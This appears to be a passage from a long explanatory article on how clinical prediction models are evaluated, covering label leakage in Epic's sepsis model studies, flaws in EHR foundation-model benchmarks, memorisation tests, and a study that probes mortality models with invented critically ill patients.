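| Predictions counted | Epic model's AUROC | Baseline's AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 0.60 |
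| before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 0.51 |

The baseline lost 0.09 although it had no orders to rely on, so much of the Epic model's loss of 0.15 probably has nothing to do with orders either. The remaining 0.06 or so is the evidence that the Epic model depended on them. (Even the baseline may contain some suspicion, because nurses' assessments reflect how worried they are.)

The scoring method may explain some of the loss that the two models share. Patients without sepsis have no onset time, so their highest score presumably comes from the whole stay, which lasted a median of 86 hours. Half of the septic patients met the criteria within 5 hours of admission. More hours of scoring give a patient more chances to reach a high score, so cutting scores off early only for septic patients makes them look less at risk by comparison. That would also explain how an AUROC could fall slightly below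 0.5.

The study establishes that the model gave Michigan's doctors no useful warning before they began to act, but it only suggests why. In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, Jenna Wiens, who led the research, said the team suspected that some of the data reflected clinicians' own belief that a patient might have sepsis. An auditor could check this with a behavioural test, deleting the antibiotic order from patients' records and seeing whether the model's score changes. This is especially easy in a logistic regression, because the weight on the antibiotic input gives the size of the effect directly, and Epic says its customers can see the formula.

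The cut-off is also debatable. A lactate test or an antibiotic order does not always mean that someone suspects sepsis, so some of the predictions that Kamran and colleagues excluded may have been made before anyone suspected it. But excluding only the predictions made after an order for antibiotics or fluids raised the AUROC only slightly, to 0.55.

### A second version with a different definition

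Epic released a new version of the model in 2022. The new version uses gradient-boosted trees instead of logistic regression. These are a long series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. Hospitals can also retrain the model on their own patients. Epic replaced the billing codes with Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis. The company points out in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* that this definition did not exist when it developed the first version. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations still had the old one.

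*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, including Michigan. The new version's AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, and the old version's was between 0.65 and 0.84. When only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture were counted, the new version's AUROC was still between 0.80 and 0.90. At Michigan, this restriction lowered it from 0.82 to 0.80, a far smaller drop than the old version's, which was from 0.62 to 0.47. The two drops were measured on different patients and with different definitions of sepsis, however.

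This is an improvement, and on this evidence the second version does more than react to clinicians' orders. But false alarms are still common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold ranged from a score of 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so a hospital can't simply copy another's.

Whether a patient counts as having sepsis also still depends on clinicians' decisions. Sepsis-3 requires organ dysfunction and a suspected infection, and the researchers treated an infection as suspected if the record showed a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics. A patient with sepsis whom nobody treated therefore counts as not having it. If the model flags such a patient, the alert counts as a false alarm, even though finding missed patients is the best reason to have the model.

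The alarms were also live during this study. An alarm might prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders could then cause a borderline patient to be counted as a confirmed case of sepsis. Wong and colleagues considered this problem and found that the number of sepsis cases had not risen noticeably since the new version went live, which makes a large effect unlikely.

Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, avoided the problem with a silent trial, in which the model scored live patients without showing clinicians the results. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 198,494 encounters, using a model trained on the group's own patients. The AUROC was 0.89 for Sepsis-3, 0.94 for the definition used in US hospital quality reporting, and 0.85 for the CDC's surveillance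 definition.

Dutta and colleagues also repeated the test that Kamran and colleagues had devised. Counting only predictions made before cultures or intravenous antibiotics did not lower the AUROC for Sepsis-3, and they conclude that the new version performs about as well before clinicians recognise sepsis. But their study already dates Sepsis-3 onset from the culture or the antibiotics, so this cut-off removes almost no predictions. The AUROC of 0.89 was, in effect, already based on predictions made before those orders, which is to the model's credit. Lactate tests are not used to date Sepsis-3 onset, and counting only predictions made before the first lactate order did lower the AUROC, to 0.75. Precision rose, however, so this restriction may also have changed which patients were being compared.

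The mix of patients also affects the headline figure. About 68% of these encounters were emergency visits after which the patient went home. Most of these patients were plainly not septic, so they were easy to rank below septic patients. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, for whom doctors face harder decisions, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.75.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) report an even worse result in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a preprint from the Tufts hospitals near Boston. They ran the new version silently, without local retraining, on 31,951 hospitalisations. The AUROC was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score. It averaged only 0.62 when they tested, hour by hour, whether a high score in the previous two hours meant that sepsis would begin within the next eight, and there were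 about 24 false alarms for every true one.

For septic patients, the first method used the highest score in the eight hours before onset and ignored earlier false alarms. For everyone else it used the whole stay, but those stays were mostly short, with a median of 4.7 hours, which left little time for a false alarm. Most sepsis also begins early in the stay, so a model that gives high scores to new arrivals gains an advantage when the evaluation mixes early and late hours. The hourly method removes that advantage by comparing patients at the same point in their stay.

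Many hospitals silence an alarm for some hours after it sounds. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of silence, the AUROC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms in patients who later became septic suppressed later, useful alarms. Other studies found much better results for individual predictions. Dutta and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.84 for sepsis within eight hours, using a locally trained model and a different way of averaging. The Tufts result therefore shows how much the scoring method can matter, but it is a poor estimate of how the model performs elsewhere.

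### Whether the alarms help patients

None of these evaluations measured whether patients did better because of the alarm. Epic has long argued that this is the right question. It responded to the 2024 study by pointing to hospitals that had reported better outcomes with the same model, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*.

The best evidence for that view comes from a randomised test of the first version in an emergency department. Over five months, about 600 patients received either standard sepsis care or the same care with the alarm added. In AJMC's *Using AI to Improve Sepsis-Related Outcomes by Focusing Less on Tech*, the people who ran the test say that withholding the alarm came to seem unethical, and they attribute much of the success of such projects to staff and process.

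An alarm could speed up treatment even when it comes after the doctor's first order. A doctor may order a blood culture and then get called away, or an antibiotic may sit in the pharmacy, and a reminder can shorten those delays. Kamran and colleagues tested whether the model detects sepsis before clinicians do, and their result does not rule out this benefit. But they cite a study by Burgin and colleagues in which patients with sepsis did not get antibiotics any sooner with the Epic model. The randomised test, with around 600 patients, was too small to show whether the alarm saves lives.

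In a before-and-after study, Cull and colleagues reported a larger benefit, with 44% lower odds of death from sepsis after their hospital introduced an alert based on the model. Dutta and colleagues doubt this figure because the study identified sepsis from billing codes and the project may have led staff to diagnose milder cases. Suppose a hospital has 100 patients with diagnosed sepsis and 20 die. With the alarm, staff also diagnose 50 patients with milder sepsis, of whom 2 die. The death rate among diagnosed patients falls from 20% to under 15% even if the alarm changes no patient's outcome.

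A different sepsis alarm has stronger results. Scientific American's *Algorithm That Detects Sepsis Cut Deaths by Nearly 20 Percent* describes a two-year study in which clinicians began treatment nearly two hours sooner. The study did not assign patients at random either, so some of the difference may be due to the staff who answered alarms quickly or the patients they were treating.

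## Mortality, readmission and phenotyping benchmarks for EHR foundation models

The measured performance of the first Epic sepsis model depended on where researchers cut off the record. Scores on the benchmarks that developers use to compare EHR foundation models also depend on this cutoff. A benchmark is a shared dataset with fixed prediction tasks and a fixed scoring method. Death in hospital is among the most common tasks. The outcome is clear, but signs of approaching death appear in the record beforehand, including orders for comfort care, withdrawal of treatment and a recognisable pattern in blood tests.

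Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, compared mortality prediction scores with and without data from the end of the stay. They used FlatASCEND, a small foundation model that turns each event in a record into a list of 384 numbers, called a dense representation. They averaged these lists over each patient's record and fitted a logistic regression to the averages. A much simpler baseline used only counts of each kind of event, excluding the entry that records the death. Besides MIMIC-IV, they tested on eICU, a database of intensive care stays from many American hospitals.

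| Data | Input | AUROC, full stay | AUROC, first 48 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV | dense representations | 0.975 | 0.914 |
| MIMIC-IV | event counts | 0.945 | 0.864 |
| eICU | dense representations | 0.967 | 0.880 |
| eICU | event counts | 0.855 | 0.827 |

An AUROC of 0.975 means that the model assigns the survivor a higher risk in 2.5% of pairs of one patient who died and one who survived. With only the first 48 hours of MIMIC-IV data, this share rises to 8.6%.

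Leakage probably doesn't account for the whole difference, because two days of data also contain less legitimate information about how ill someone is. A patient who dies on day 12 may look fairly well on day 2. Still, the full-stay score has no clinical value, because the outcome is already known by the end of the stay.

Sainsbury and colleagues call the 48-hour window leakage-safe, which slightly overstates its protection. If a doctor orders comfort care in hour 30, the order is still in the input. The hospital has that information by hour 48, but the output of a model that relies on it only reflects what the staff have already decided, much as the sepsis alarm did.

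The cut-off also has to be the same for everyone. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* describes the common mistake of using data up to the event for patients who had it and data from the full stay for everyone else. Steps that usually come shortly before discharge, such as weaning from a ventilator, then reveal that a patient did not have the event.

Even with a proper window, one poorly chosen input can reveal the outcome. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) reports an audit of a model that predicts death using data from the first 48 hours of intensive care. Along with age and sex, an earlier version had received the total length of the intensive care stay, which nobody knows until the stay ends. Longer stays were associated with death, so this input leaked information about the outcome.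 The researchers removed it and replaced all their earlier results.

### Diagnosis codes from the same admission

Diagnosis codes are a larger source of leakage, because coders assign them after discharge. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict death from each admission's diagnosis codes alone. They used 422,534 admissions from MIMIC-IV, 2.0% of which ended in death. Logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.976, about the same as FlatASCEND's representations of the entire stay.

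The codes with the largest weights explain why. A code for cardiac arrest multiplied the odds of death by 220, one for brain death by 113 and one for palliative care by 98. A less obvious code, for superficial injury to the cornea, ranked 17th in importance in one of the other models. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that clinicians bother to document such minor problems when a patient is stable. If so, that model used the code as a sign of how worried the staff were.

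They then checked how often published models use such codes. They searched for studies that built prediction models on MIMIC-III or MIMIC-IV and reviewed the 100 with the most citations per year. Of these, 92 predicted an outcome during the same admission, and 37 of the 92 (40.2%) used diagnosis codes from that admission as inputs. The documentation of both databases warns against this.

The count does not measure how much each of the 37 models gained from the codes. Some codes stand for conditions that doctors would have known about from the start, such as diabetes. Ramadan and colleagues suspect that studies on private hospital data are no better, but they have no evidence on this.

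They recommend using only information that the record system had already stored at the moment of prediction. Codes from earlier admissions usually meet this requirement. The flags that mark a condition as present on admission don't solve the problem, because coders add them even later than the codes themselves.

### What a readmission label measures

Whether a patient is readmitted depends on more than illness. An intensive care unit that is short of beds may move patients to a ward early and then have to take some of them back. A patient who lives alone may return with a problem that a relative could have managed at home. Someone without insurance or transport may not return, or may go to a nearer hospital whose records are not in the model's data. Unless the definition excludes them, patients who die at home a week after discharge get the same "not readmitted" label as patients who recover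 fully.

Suppose 100 patients live near the hospital, 100 live far away, and 30 in each group relapse within a month. Of these, 27 of the nearby patients return to the hospital, but only 15 of the distant ones do. A model that predicts a readmission risk of 27% for the first group and 15% for the second is perfectly calibrated. If the hospital sends its follow-up nurses to the patients with the highest predicted risk, it will neglect the distant patients, who relapse just as often. A manager could still use the same predictions to plan next month's beds.

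Models score lower on predicting readmission than on predicting death. Gupta, Delaney and Russo (2026), in *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks*, rewrote MIMIC-IV records as text and trained Mistral-7B, a general language model, to make predictions from them. Its AUROC was 0.775 for readmission within 30 days and 0.932 for death in hospital, predicted at admission. Placidi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining EHR Foundation Models with Patient-Aware Sampling*, used a foundation model to simulate each patient's future many times and counted how often the simulated patient returned to intensive care before leaving hospital. On two releases of MIMIC-IV, their main model scored 0.73 and 0.71 for return to intensive care, compared with 0.88 and 0.85 for death there.

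Caruana and colleagues' interpretable model had already reached 0.783 for 30-day readmission in 2015. It used different patients, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but a far larger model has not produced a clearly better one. One likely reason is that the record lacks much of what determines readmission, such as who is at home to help.

Gupta and colleagues' model was also well calibrated for readmission, with an average gap between predicted and observed rates of about half a percentage point. As in the invented example, this means it predicts who comes back under current arrangements, which is little help in identifying who relapses.

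### Phenotypes and the habits of coders

Diagnosis codes are flawed prediction targets for phenotyping. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation*, a tutorial for researchers, explains that coders may omit or exaggerate conditions. A code can also represent a diagnosis that doctors considered before settling on another. Codes for emergency patients may cover only the complaint that brought them in, while codes for inpatients may include long-standing diseases unrelated to the visit.

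Two people with the same kidney disease can have different codes in their records. If one goes to the emergency department with a broken wrist and then goes home, while the other stays in hospital for an operation, only the second may get a code for kidney disease. In a benchmark that covers both kinds of visit, a model can therefore raise its score by learning that inpatients have longer lists of codes, without getting any better at recognising kidney disease.

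The 25-condition task that Harutyunyan and colleagues introduced includes only intensive care patients, but it has a similar weakness. *LLM4EHR* notes that the task's labels cover the whole hospital stay, while the model receives data only from intensive care. A condition diagnosed on the ward a week later still counts as present.

The model can also infer diagnosis codes from treatments, because its input covers the complete intensive care stay. Insulin orders, for example, are a good clue that a coder will list diabetes. A model that does this well could help a billing department check its codes, but the doctor who ordered the insulin would learn nothing new from it.

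Jeanselme and colleagues avoid part of this problem by using validated definitions and timing rules. They also include only patients already at risk, which makes the tasks harder because a model can no longer reach a high AUROC by separating 80-year-olds with heart disease from healthy 20-year-olds.

### Scrambling the names of medical events

A high score might still reflect medical knowledge. Gupta and colleagues' model takes descriptions as input, such as the name of a drug or a laboratory test, so it could use what Mistral-7B had learned about those words from ordinary text. In experiments relevant to this question, the researchers changed the descriptions in two ways.

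In the hashed version, they replaced each description with a meaningless identifier, using the same one for every event of the same kind. In the scrambled version, they shuffled the descriptions among a patient's own events of the same category. A potassium result might carry the name of a kidney test, and a dose of heparin might carry the name of another drug the patient received. The table compares the results with those of two models that don't use the descriptions. One is a boosted-tree model trained on code counts, and the other is a neural network trained on sequences of codes.

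| Model and input | AUROC, death in hospital | AUROC, death in intensive care | AUROC, 30-day readmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, intact text | 0.932 | 0.887 | 0.775 |
| Mistral-7B, hashed descriptions | 0.873 | 0.766 | 0.736 |
| Mistral-7B, scrambled descriptions | 0.869 | 0.791 | 0.728 |
| boosted trees, code counts | 0.868 | 0.817 | 0.742 |
| code-based network | 0.911 | 0.866 | 0.765 |

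A model can therefore reach an AUROC of about 0.87 for death in hospital, which would probably look good on its own, without representing what its inputs mean. Scrambling the text does make the predictions worse, nearly doubling the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 6.8% to 13.1%. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the language model's knowledge of medical words contributes to its performance.

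That seems right, but words probably contribute less than the full drop of 0.06. The code-based network learned from the records alone which events tend to occur together, and it reached 0.911 without any words. Another code-based model, CLMBR-T, which its developers had trained on 2.57 million other patients, reached 0.915. Compared with these two models, the advantage of using words is closer to 0.02. Hashing may also harm a language model simply because the model handles nonsense strings badly. In predicting death in intensive care, Mistral-7B with hashes did worse than boosted trees that only count codes.

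Scrambling moves descriptions around within one patient's record, so a patient with a code for heart failure still has the words "heart failure" somewhere in the text. A model can still use those words, but it loses the link between each name and the right time or measurement. The scrambled result therefore doesn't show that the model ignores medical meaning.

The intact model does use measurements, since removing the numerical values lowered its AUROC for death in hospital to 0.913. Removing the text that gives the time between events, while keeping the events in order, made almost no difference. To a doctor, a fall in blood pressure over an hour means something very different from a fall over a month, but a model can apparently do almost as well on the benchmark without learning that difference.

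### Beyond the AUROC

Jeanselme and colleagues built their benchmark, FoMoH, because earlier comparisons often relied on one hospital, a few inconsistently defined tasks and the AUROC alone. Its 14 tasks are to predict 11 phenotypes, death, readmission and a hospital stay of more than seven days. They trained six foundation models on records from more than 6 million patients at Columbia's medical centre in New York, and separately on MIMIC-IV, where they used only six of the tasks.

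They compared these models with the best of four conventional models on each task. The conventional models apply logistic regression or boosted trees to event counts and similar summaries. They ranked the seven models compared on each task from 1 (best) to 7 for discrimination (measured by AUROC), calibration and fairness. A model ranks well on fairness if its performance differs little between groups defined by sex, race or how often people use health care. The table shows the average ranks of the conventional models and of the two foundation models with the best discrimination in both datasets.

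| Model | Dataset | Discrimination | Calibration | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOTOR | Columbia | 1.79 | 4.71 | 3.20 |
| CEHR-GPT | Columbia | 3.43 | 2.86 | 3.71 |
| best conventional model | Columbia | 3.57 | 3.00 | 6.12 |
| MOTOR | MIMIC-IV | 1.33 | 4.67 | 3.08 |
| CEHR-GPT | MIMIC-IV | 2.00 | 4.17 | 3.58 |
| best conventional model | MIMIC-IV | 4.33 | 4.67 | 6.33 |

MOTOR is clearly the best at ranking patients, but at Columbia most of its competitors estimate risk more accurately. A hospital choosing by AUROC would still pick MOTOR, despite its weaker calibration. Ranking the models exaggerates small differences, though, and Jeanselme and colleagues note that the calibration gaps are small when the final training step uses 100,000 labelled cases. With few labelled cases, the conventional models have a more reliable advantage in calibration.

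Foundation models do better on fairness in both datasets, but this result is limited because many records don't include the patient's race. A model can also perform poorly for every group and still show only a small gap between them.

Foundation models helped most when labelled cases were scarce, which is one of the main reasons for building them. However, they offered little or no advantage for two rare conditions, ischaemic stroke and a type of leukaemia, each of which affected fewer than 1% of the patients in its group. The researchers suspect that training on general records doesn't preserve the information needed to recognise such conditions. Fine-tuning the whole network did not reliably help, and on MIMIC-IV it worsened predictions of stroke and a fatty liver disease.

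### Moving a model from Boston to Chicago

Most of these scores come from patients at the hospital that supplied the training data. Burkhart, Ramadan and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation models for electronic health records*, trained a model with about a billion parameters on MIMIC-IV data from Boston and tested it on 53,991 hospital stays at the University of Chicago. The model used data from the first 24 hours of each stay to predict four outcomes. For two of them, intensive care and mechanical ventilation, the test excluded patients who had already received that treatment in those 24 hours.

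The researchers tried three versions of the foundation model. In the first, they left it unchanged and fitted a logistic regression to its representations of the Boston patients. In the second, they fine-tuned the whole model on Boston data. In the third, they fine-tuned it again on about 7,000 stays from Chicago.

| Outcome | Version 1, Boston | Version 1, Chicago | Version 2, Chicago | Version 3, Chicago |
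|---|---|---|---|---|
| death in hospital | 0.902 | 0.878 | 0.914 | 0.892 |
| stay of a week or more | 0.783 | 0.651 | 0.750 | 0.727 |
| intensive care admission | 0.795 | 0.529 | 0.615 | 0.766 |
| mechanical ventilation | 0.853 | 0.610 | 0.675 | 0.808 |

Predictions of death were almost as accurate in Chicago as in the original city, while predictions of intensive care admission fell nearly to chance. A plausible explanation is that dying patients look much the same in both cities, whereas each hospital has its own rules about who goes to intensive care. Training on local data improved predictions of intensive care admission and ventilation the most, which fits this explanation because doctors decide on both.

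Local training slightly lowered the model's scores for predicting death and length of stay. The Chicago patients in the local training data first came to the hospital in March and early April 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, and the test patients came later. The model may therefore have learned patterns from those first weeks that no longer held for the test patients.

Record-keeping also differed. The first day of a stay produced an average of 97 entries in the Boston test data and 405 in Chicago. An automatic check for unusual patients, set up on the Boston data, flagged 48% of Chicago stays and 9% of Boston stays. The model predicted death about equally well for flagged and unflagged patients, and did badly on intensive care for both. Such a check would therefore have shown that the Chicago data was different, but not which predictions to distrust.

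Other transfers also had mixed results. Jeanselme and colleagues took a model trained at Stanford and fitted only the final logistic regression to Columbia's patients. It consistently did worse than the same kind of model trained at Columbia, and worse than the conventional models. But the FlatASCEND model that reached 0.880 on eICU had learned its representations from MIMIC-IV, and only its last step was fitted to eICU patients. CLMBR-T did well on MIMIC-IV after fine-tuning, even though its vocabulary covered only 79.4% of the events and the rest were dropped.

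### Testing for memorised patients

A large model could also do well on patients it has memorised, which would not help with new ones. Researchers usually guard against this by keeping all of a person's admissions in either the training data or the test data. This fails if someone downloads a model trained on all of MIMIC-IV and tests it on MIMIC-IV patients. Memorisation is also a privacy risk, since a model might reveal a diagnosis to anyone who knows a little about a patient.

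*An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) introduces six tests and applies them to EHRMamba2, a model trained on MIMIC-IV that can continue a patient's record. The first test measures how closely the generated events match the patient's actual events. The match improved as the model received more of the record, but the closest matches were mostly routine laboratory tests with normal results, which are easy to guess.

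The second test measures how well the model predicts sensitive diagnoses once every code directly related to them has been removed from the input. Given only a patient's age, the model predicted infectious disease, substance abuse and mental illness with AUROCs of 0.55 to 0.62. With the first 50 codes of the record, the AUROCs rose to between 0.72 and 0.75. The improvement could come from memorization or from ordinary medical inference. In one case the model predicted HIV from a very low count of certain immune cells, as a doctor might.

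A harder case was a 48-year-old who came to the emergency department with a history of falls. The model generated a diagnosis of alcohol abuse in 31% of its continuations. Tonekaboni and colleagues flagged this because they saw no relevant clue in the input, but alcohol is a common cause of falls, so the model could have inferred this diagnosis too.

The fifth test checks whether the model has memorised a patient or learned a general pattern by changing a personal detail and leaving the rest of the record alone. If the model had memorised one person, changing the age slightly should make the predicted diagnosis disappear. In the two examples that the researchers discuss in detail, the prediction stayed much the same at similar ages. For alcohol abuse, it declined in older people, which looks more like a general pattern than a memory of one patient.

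Two other tests found little sign of memorisation. The model's confidence in a record did not reliably show whether that patient had been in the training data. Probes trained to find sensitive diagnoses in its internal representations did no better than chance. But the same model could predict these diagnoses fairly well when it generated continuations, so the information may have been present in a form that the probes missed.

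The last test covers patients who are easy to identify, such as those with a diagnosis that appears only once in the training data. It raised concern about two codes, one for dependence on sedatives and one for a mild manic episode. Both codes are nearly equivalent to the sensitive diagnosis, so they are weak evidence of memorisation. Overall, the tests found no clear case of a memorised patient in this one model. A useful further check would be to run the same prompts on similar patients from outside the training data, whom the model can't have memorised.

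### What better benchmarks could fix

Benchmarks are useful partly because they let researchers rerun models on shared data, which is how most of the faults described so far came to light. They also let researchers change one thing and measure its effect. Placidi and colleagues, for instance, kept their model the same and changed only how they drew training examples. The usual method joins all patients' records into one long stream, so a single example can mix several patients' records, and patients with long records dominate. Choosing a patient first and then a stretch of that patient's record raised the average AUROC on four tasks by slightly less than 0.01 on both releases of MIMIC-IV.

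A difference of 0.01 in AUROC between two models could easily be due to chance. In one study, the AUROC for predicting death in intensive care was 0.885, 0.848 and 0.882 at three neighbouring settings of the weight given to long records.

Better design can remove much of the leakage. A benchmark can fix the moment of prediction, use only data stored by then, and leave out codes from the current stay. It can also include a model that only counts events, so that readers can see how much of a score is achievable by counting alone. Testing on patients from a second hospital would expose failures like the one with intensive care in Chicago. FoMoH shows that benchmarks can also report calibration and differences between groups.

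However, changing the time window cannot remove the effect of treatment on the outcome. If intensive care saves most pneumonia patients with asthma, a model will still score well by rating them as low risk, even on a benchmark with flawless timing. A larger dataset also won't make readmission a measure of relapse, or a billing code a diagnosis. Researchers would have to collect different labels, for example by contacting patients after discharge or having doctors review the records, which is slow and expensive.

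A benchmark also cannot measure what happens when clinicians act on a prediction. Jeanselme and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own work and call for clinical trials. A test set also contains only patients the hospital treated, and an average over thousands of them can hide serious errors on a few. For example, patients with a dangerously abnormal heart rate but otherwise normal results may be too rare to affect the AUROC, even though a wrong prediction could be fatal for them.

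## Mortality models tested on invented critical patients

Auditors can test a model on patients this rare by inventing them. In *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*, Pias, Afrose and colleagues (2025) took the records of intensive care patients who were doing well and changed their vital signs to dangerous values. They then checked whether each model's predicted risk of death rose enough to trigger an alert. On average, the mortality models missed 66% of the dangerous conditions, called "injuries" in the study.

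The study covers two prediction tasks, each with two datasets. The first is to predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours of an intensive care stay, using 21,139 MIMIC-III stays that Harutyunyan and colleagues had prepared and 30,681 stays from eICU. The second is to predict whether a cancer patient will survive five years, using data from SEER, a US cancer registry, on 248,751 people with breast cancer and 205,555 with lung cancer.

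The researchers trained types of model that are common in medical research and did not test any commercial products. They tested three mortality models most thoroughly. One was a logistic regression on 714 summary numbers, and the other two were LSTMs, neural networks that process a time series hour by hour and carry a summary forward. The plain LSTM has 7,569 adjustable weights, while the channel-wise LSTM, which processes each variable separately before combining them, has 153,025.

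### Moving vital signs to dangerous values

Nearly all the tests started from the records of five MIMIC-III patients who had survived and whose vital signs were in the healthy range. To test one vital sign, the researchers went through values from the lowest to the highest in the dataset. For each value, they filled all 48 hours with readings scattered around it and left the rest of the record unchanged. An invented patient might breathe 45 times a minute for two days while every other vital sign remained normal. In other tests, they changed two or six vital signs at once, or the patient's level of consciousness.

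A model counted as recognising a critical case if its predicted risk was above its alert threshold, which the researchers had set using real patients. In the tests of single vital signs, the threshold was 0.22. The researchers labelled every invented patient whose vital signs stayed in a critical range as a death. Two doctors reviewed 18 of the 177,507 invented cases, and the labels for the rest came from published ranges for healthy people.

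| Critical cases recognised | Logistic regression | LSTM | Channel-wise LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| one vital sign abnormal | 37.7% | 37.8% | 22.4% |
| several vital signs abnormal | 6.2% | 45.7% | 69.3% |

Logistic regression did badly in the second test because its predicted risk can only rise or only fall as a variable increases. Fever and hypothermia are both dangerous, but a single weight on temperature can't represent that. Thirteen of the 17 variables had negative weights, and when all six vital signs were dangerously high, the model always predicted a lower risk than for the original healthy patient.

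The channel-wise LSTM had the opposite problem. It usually raised its predicted risk when six vital signs were abnormal, but barely raised it when only one was. It gave patients who were breathing dangerously fast an average predicted risk of only 0.05.

Logistic regression did best on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which scores eye opening, speech and movement and gives lower totals to less conscious patients. It predicted a risk of death of at least 0.3 for every severe case. The channel-wise LSTM predicted almost no risk for 15 severe cases, and its other predictions were erratic. For a patient with normal speech and eye opening but no movement, it predicted a risk of 0.01, which rose to 0.58 when the movement score improved from 1 to 3.

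Other types of model had different gaps. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, reacted to both high and low systolic blood pressure but missed very slow breathing and high fever. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, responded to most vital signs but not to very fast breathing. Boosted trees hardly reacted to anything, despite doing well on the ordinary test data. Retraining the LSTM with extra weight on the patients who died, or with artificial patients resembling them, didn't help much.

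### Using gradient ascent to generate patients

There are far too many possible 48-hour records to try them all, so Pias and colleagues also used gradient ascent, in which the model's own calculations determine which values to change.

To train a neural network, a computer works out whether a small change in each weight would raise or lower the prediction error, then changes the weights to lower it. Gradient ascent applies the same calculation to the patient's record. The weights stay fixed, and each step changes the record $x$ in the direction that raises the error $L$ fastest:

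$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial x}$$

Here $\eta$ sets the step size. Because the starting patient survived, the error rises whenever the predicted risk of death rises. Suppose a slightly lower temperature raises the error a lot, slightly faster breathing raises it a little, and a different glucose level has no effect. The first step then mostly lowers the temperature, speeds up the breathing a little, and leaves glucose unchanged. After many steps, the record describes someone who gets steadily worse over two days.

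The researchers used the plain LSTM to generate 12 such patients from three more survivors, and two doctors agreed that all 12 were at high risk. The LSTM recognised 8 of them, and the other two models recognised 4 each.

These counts are hard to interpret because the method is designed to produce cases near the LSTM's alert threshold. The cases the LSTM caught had average predicted risks of 0.22 or 0.23, barely enough for an alert. A few more steps would probably have pushed the missed cases over the threshold too.

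The values that the method changed are more informative. When it could alter several vital signs, it lowered oxygen saturation and temperature in the last 24 hours, which suggests that the LSTM relies on them. Yet the LSTM hardly reacted when the researchers lowered oxygen saturation alone, perhaps because oxygen affects its predictions only in combination with other abnormal values. A gradient describes the effect of small changes to one record, so it can't show how important a variable is in general.

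Gradient ascent also requires access to the model's internals, which a hospital may not have for a product it buys. It does not work directly on decision trees, because their predictions change in jumps.

### Mapping the network's activations

The researchers recorded the outputs of the 16 units in one of the LSTM's layers to see where the model lost information about a vital sign. They drew these outputs as a coloured grid, with the vital sign's value along one side and the units along the other. For example, if a unit's colour changes as the temperature falls, that unit responds to temperature.

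Most units changed little as glucose or diastolic blood pressure varied. The average difference in activation between the normal and critical ranges was mostly 0.01 to 0.04, on a scale from 0 to 1. For low temperature and fast breathing, the difference was 0.14 to 0.16, and the LSTM's predicted risk also rose more for these two.

A flat map is good evidence that the model does not respond to a change, because everything the later layers receive passes through these units. A colourful map is weaker evidence that the model does respond, since the later layers may not use the information. In this study, the maps mainly confirmed the results of the behavioural tests.

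### Cancer patients labelled as deaths

The main cancer survival model was a small neural network. The researchers changed the tumour's size, its grade (how abnormal and fast-growing the cells are), and the number of lymph nodes containing cancer. The breast cancer model was right on 48.9% of the invented cases, compared with a widely reported 90% for deaths in the ordinary test data. When only tumour size changed, it raised no alerts at any size. When all three variables were severe, it raised alerts for at least 90% of patients.

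However, the labels for these patients are doubtful. The researchers counted breast cancers of grades 2 to 4 as cases that should trigger an alert. In the registry, 79% of patients with grade 4 tumours (2,362 of 3,002) survived five years. The model raises an alert when predicted survival falls below 71%, so it should not raise one for a typical grade 4 patient. When the researchers changed the records of patients who had survived to show a grade 4 tumour, the model raised alerts for 6.7% of them. The researchers treat this low rate as a failure, but it may be largely because most patients with grade 4 tumours survive.

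The lung cancer model looked much better, raising alerts for 80% of the cases with altered tumour size and 93% of those with altered lymph nodes. But 84% of the real lung cancer patients had died within five years, so a model that predicted death for nearly everyone would also have done well.

### Objections to the invented patients

The mortality labels have a similar weakness. Doctors urgently treat patients with dangerous vital signs, and treated patients often survive. For example, most people who arrive in hospital with very high blood sugar from diabetic ketoacidosis recover with insulin and fluids. A model trained on their records should predict a fairly low risk of death, for the same reason that the pneumonia models rated asthma patients as low risk.

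Pias and colleagues note that individual vital signs have somewhat similar distributions in patients who died and patients who survived. They see this as one reason models fail to learn what a dangerous value means. The similarity also suggests that one extreme value may not be a strong sign that a treated patient will die.

Some invented patients could hardly exist. A person whose oxygen saturation stays dangerously low for two days normally breathes faster and has a faster heartbeat, and staff respond with oxygen or a ventilator. The coma tests included a patient who holds a normal conversation but neither opens their eyes nor moves. A model could not learn from any training data how such a patient fares. The researchers partly addressed this problem by changing related vital signs together and staying within the range of recorded values, but a combination of six values can still be impossible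 even if each value is possible individually.

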